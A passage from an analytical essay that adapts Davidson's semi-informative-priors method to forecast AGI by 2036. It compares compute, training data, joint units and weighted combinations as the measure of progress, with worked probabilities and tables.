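With his preferred X of 5, b is 27.3, and the cautious case gives 3.34/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.34), or 6.9 percent. The formula comes close to all the figures he published for a first-trial probability of 1/300:

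| X | $100 million, formula | $100 million, Davidson | $100 billion, formula | $100 billion, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 13% | 21.5% | 22% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 7.0% | 12.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Davidson's preferred value of X comes from the 44-fold saving in compute that Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet. The compute needed halved 5.5 times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. But they retrained networks on the same images, so they couldn't measure what researchers had gained by building better datasets. If work on data also counts, a doubling of research is worth more doublings of compute, and X should be higher. Raising X to 10 lowers the forecast to 4.4 or 8.1 percent.

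The central estimate of 15 percent is higher than most of these figures because Davidson averaged this method with three others based on biology. Two of those start counting only at 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute needed to run a human brain for two weeks, on the grounds that developers would need at least that much to test an AGI. GPT-3 used only about 2.5 orders of magnitude more. One of the two methods gives even odds of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution. That is 20 orders of magnitude above the starting point, so b equals 20. In the cautious case, this method gives 3.34/(20 + 2.5 + 3.34), or 13 percent. Counting all 17.7 orders since 1956 as failures would have reduced that to 8 percent.

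### Training compute since 2021

Compute has grown much faster than in Davidson's cautious case, which assumed growth of 3.34 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4 already used 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 in 2025. Spending has also passed the $100 million that the cautious case assumed for 2036. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending has been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that pace it would rise from $300 million to Davidson's aggressive figure of $100 billion in under seven years.

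Growth may slow before then. A run costing $100 billion would take two and a half years of Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure, even at the rate that You reports for the third quarter of 2026. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, but according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The largest runs can't take a growing share of the world's chips forever. Developers have also been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

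Suppose nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, and Grok 4 is still the largest run. If training compute then grew fivefold a year for ten years, it would rise by 7 orders of magnitude, and the chance of AGI in that time would be 7/(27.3 + 20.9 + 7), or 13 percent. If it grew only as fast as chip sales, it would rise by 4 orders of magnitude, and the chance would be 8 percent. Using calendar years as the unit gives 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent. The choice of unit still changes the estimate by a factor of three to five. Anyone who thinks current systems are close to AGI should give a much higher figure.

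### Data as the unit

A forecaster who believes that data drives progress could define a trial as a 1 percent increase in the largest training dataset. The following calculation only illustrates how such a forecast would work. Like Davidson's, it runs from 2020 to 2036.

The count of past trials could begin with a corpus of a million words, the usual size for language research until about 2001. That is about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, so k, the number of past trials, is 5.35 orders of magnitude. If the future supply is capped at the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of human-written text, n, the number of future trials, is 3.

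If the supply of data has no cap, datasets could keep growing at their recent rate. The datasets of large language models double about every eight months, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which is also the source of the compute figure in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). At the eight-month pace, datasets would double 24 times in sixteen years, growing by 7.2 orders of magnitude. The largest would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens, roughly 17,000 times the estimated stock of text, so nearly all of it would have to come from machines, cameras or other sources.

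The forecaster also has to choose b. One way is to decide how many orders of magnitude of compute are equivalent to one order of magnitude of data, and divide Davidson's 27.3 by that number. The two trends in the AI Index suggest 8/5, or 1.6, which makes b 17.1. This choice is convenient but has little justification, since the trends show how fast compute and data grew but not how much each contributed. Compute-optimal training suggests a ratio of about 2, and OpenAI's earlier rule suggests 3.7.

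| Starting corpus | Orders of compute per order of data | Chance by 2036, capped | Chance by 2036, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 1.6 | 12% | 24% |
| 1,000 words | 1.6 | 11% | 22% |
| 100 million words | 1.6 | 13% | 26% |
| 1 million words | 1 | 8% | 18% |
| 1 million words | 2 | 14% | 28% |
| 1 million words | 3.7 | 19% | 36% |

Changing the starting corpus by a factor of 100,000 makes little difference. The cap roughly halves the chance in every row, and its exact size matters less than whether there is one. Under the first row's assumptions, the chance is 10 percent with a cap of 100 trillion tokens and 14 percent with a cap of 1,000 trillion, the ends of the estimated range for the stock. The exchange rate matters about as much as the cap, and nobody has measured it.

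These figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson's 7 and 13 percent, because he assumed slower growth. If compute doubles every five months from 2020 to 2036, it grows by 11.6 orders of magnitude, and his method gives 20 percent. On the same trends, counting capped data instead of compute lowers the forecast from 20 to 12 percent.

Oddly, the capped version also gives AGI no chance of arriving once the data supply runs out, because there are no more trials. If datasets double every eight months, that happens in about 2027, and more compute or new algorithms don't change the forecast for later years. Qwen3 was already trained on 36 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.92 orders of magnitude before the cap. If AGI hasn't arrived by that dataset size, the chance that it ever will is 0.92/(17.1 + 5.35 + 3), or 3.6 percent. Few people who think data matters most would accept that forecast.

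### When the choice of unit makes no difference

Suppose compute always grows by 2 orders of magnitude when data grows by 1, as it roughly does under compute-optimal training. A forecaster who counts compute might have b = 30, k = 20 and n = 10, which gives 10/(30 + 20 + 10), or 17 percent. Counting data halves all three numbers, so the forecast is still 17 percent. Changing the unit only rescales the first-trial probability. A 1 percent increase in data comes with a 2 percent increase in compute, so it should have about twice the chance of success of a 1 percent increase in compute.

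This explains why the uncapped forecast in the first row of the table is close to the one for compute. The data forecast is 24 percent instead of 20 only because data didn't grow in proportion to compute in the past. If data had grown by one order of magnitude for every 1.6 orders of compute since 1956, it would have grown by 11 orders by 2020 instead of 5.35, and the additional failed trials would have lowered the data forecast to 20 percent.

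People who think data drove the breakthroughs and people who think compute did can agree on the forecast as long as both inputs keep growing together. They will disagree if the supply of data stalls, as in the capped case, if data arrives in jumps, or if compute can produce data.

The ImageNet contest's training set was about 60 times as large as PASCAL VOC's. If each 1 percent increase in data is a trial, that amounts to more than 400 trials at once. But TinyImages, which was far larger and mostly mislabelled, had brought no comparable result. InstructGPT, by contrast, was a breakthrough that used very little additional data. Even at 1,000 tokens each, its 33,000 prompts would have added only about 0.01 percent to GPT-3's training text, a hundredth of one trial. If the breakthroughs came from new kinds of data, equal percentage increases in the amount of data don't bring equal chances of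 success.

Another possible unit is the first large-scale use of a new source of data, as in Morris's list of four breakthroughs. His four sources came into use between 2012 and 2024, about four years apart on average. Dividing Davidson's 299 years by four gives b = 75. With four failures so far and three more sources by 2036, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3/(75 + 4 + 3), or 3.7 percent. Counting calendar years from the end of 2024 gives 3.2 percent. The two results are close because counting sources that arrive at a steady rate is like counting years in larger steps, so faster growth in compute doesn't raise the forecast. But the next source could arrive next year or in fifteen years, since the rate comes from only four cases, which Morris chose because they had succeeded.

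The cap on data matters less if compute can generate more data. If synthetic text and other generated examples were worth 100 times the stock of human text, the capped supply would rise from 3 to 5 orders of magnitude, and the forecast from 12 to 18 percent. If they were worth only as much as the human text, the forecast would rise to just 13 percent. Counting generated tokens isn't enough, because some are worth far more than others. AlphaGo Zero learned everything from its own games, while hundreds of millions of words with guessed labels barely helped Banko and Brill's programs. Where generated examples are as good as real ones, data grows with compute, and a forecast based on compute is the simpler choice.

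### Three ways to use both inputs

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose between data and compute could combine them in a joint unit. Davidson suggested this for researchers' labour and compute, without working it out. For data D and compute C, a trial would be a 1 percent increase in

A = D^α × C^(1−α)

The weight α is the share of progress that the forecaster attributes to data. With α = 0.5, an increase of one order of magnitude in A could come from two orders of magnitude more data, two more of compute, or one of each. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, this weight gives 18 percent for capped data, compared with 12 percent for data alone and 20 percent for compute alone.

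Scaling experiments provide some evidence about α, since they measure how a model's error changes with text and compute. They also reveal a weakness of the joint unit, which treats more compute as always able to make up for a lack of data at the same rate, when in the Chinchilla equation it can't. The joint unit is therefore reasonable while both inputs are growing but too optimistic once one stops.

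Another option is to require both inputs. Davidson's conjunctive model treats AGI as several independent goals, each with its own trials, and multiplies the chances of having achieved them by a given date. The chance that t trials since the start have been enough for one goal is t/(b + t). Davidson kept the total chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25 percent, so each of two goals must be easier than AGI as a whole, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of 1/300. The chance that both were complete was (64/163)², or 15.4 percent, by 2020, and is (80/179)², or 20 percent, by 2036. Since at least one goal was clearly incomplete in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

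(0.200 − 0.154) / (1 − 0.154) ≈ 5.4%

That is slightly more than the 4.2 percent for a single goal. Requiring two goals makes early success less likely, and because the chance for the whole century is fixed, that probability moves to later decades.

The same method can treat enough data and enough compute as two separate goals. With the recent trends, it gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if data is capped at 300 trillion tokens, and 30 percent if it isn't. Both figures are higher than those for the joint unit. With the cap, though, the chance of ever reaching AGI can't exceed about 40 percent however much compute developers add, because 300 trillion tokens may not be enough. Separate goals fit the data-centred view better than a joint unit does, since they don't let more compute replace missing data.

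The result depends heavily on what the forecaster knows about the goals. Davidson assumed only that at least one was incomplete. In an appendix he tried Laplace's 50 percent first-trial probability with goals known to be incomplete. With one incomplete goal, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20 percent. With two it was 4 percent, and with three it was 0.8 percent. Someone who is sure that AI lacks both the data and the compute should therefore be much more pessimistic than someone who thinks one of them may already be sufficient. The goals are also unlikely to be independent, because an algorithm that learned from fewer examples would reduce the need for data and might change the need for compute.

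Davidson gave each unit a weight. In his central forecast, calendar years, researcher-years and compute each started with 30 percent, and the remaining 10 percent went to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced each unit's weight according to how likely it had made AGI by 2020. For example, the compute calculation with b = 27.3 gave a 61 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by 2020, while calendar years gave 82 percent, so compute lost more of its weight. The overall forecast was about 8 percent. It falls to 4.6 percent if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025 and everything else stays the same.

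Weighting the units reduces the effect of the disagreement. If compute keeps doubling every five months, the simplified compute calculation and Davidson's other units give an overall probability of AGI of 8.7 percent. Replacing compute entirely with capped data lowers this to 6.9 percent. The change is small because the other units keep most of the weight. Weighting is the easiest way to express uncertainty about what drives progress, but the weights are subjective. Davidson proposed testing the forecasting method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities would have matched the outcomes. A similar test could compare units, but records of dataset sizes would be hard to find for most technologies.

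### Why data is harder to count

All three methods need a measure of data, and the number of tokens is a poor one. A FLOP is the same operation whether a computer uses it to recognise a cat or to translate a sentence, though some programs use FLOPs better than others. A token may come from a unique mathematical proof or from the thousandth copy of an advertisement. Even excluding duplicates, a token from the proof would count the same as one from a page of random letters. Outsiders can often estimate the compute used to train the largest companies' models, but the companies don't publish the size of their datasets.

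Forecasters could use compute multipliers to account for at least some of the benefit of better text. For example, they could count Patel and Han's twelvefold saving from better web text as 1.1 orders of magnitude of compute, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude of data if one order of magnitude of data is worth 1.6 of compute.

However, the multiplier depends on the model, the compute budget and the test. A corpus of school textbooks might help a model answer science questions without helping it repair software. AGI would have to do both, so the forecaster would need to average over a huge range of tasks and decide how much weight to give each. The ranking of two datasets can also reverse as compute grows. In the experiments with captioned pictures, someone counting trials would have recorded the strict filter as an improvement at the smallest compute budget and a setback at a larger one.
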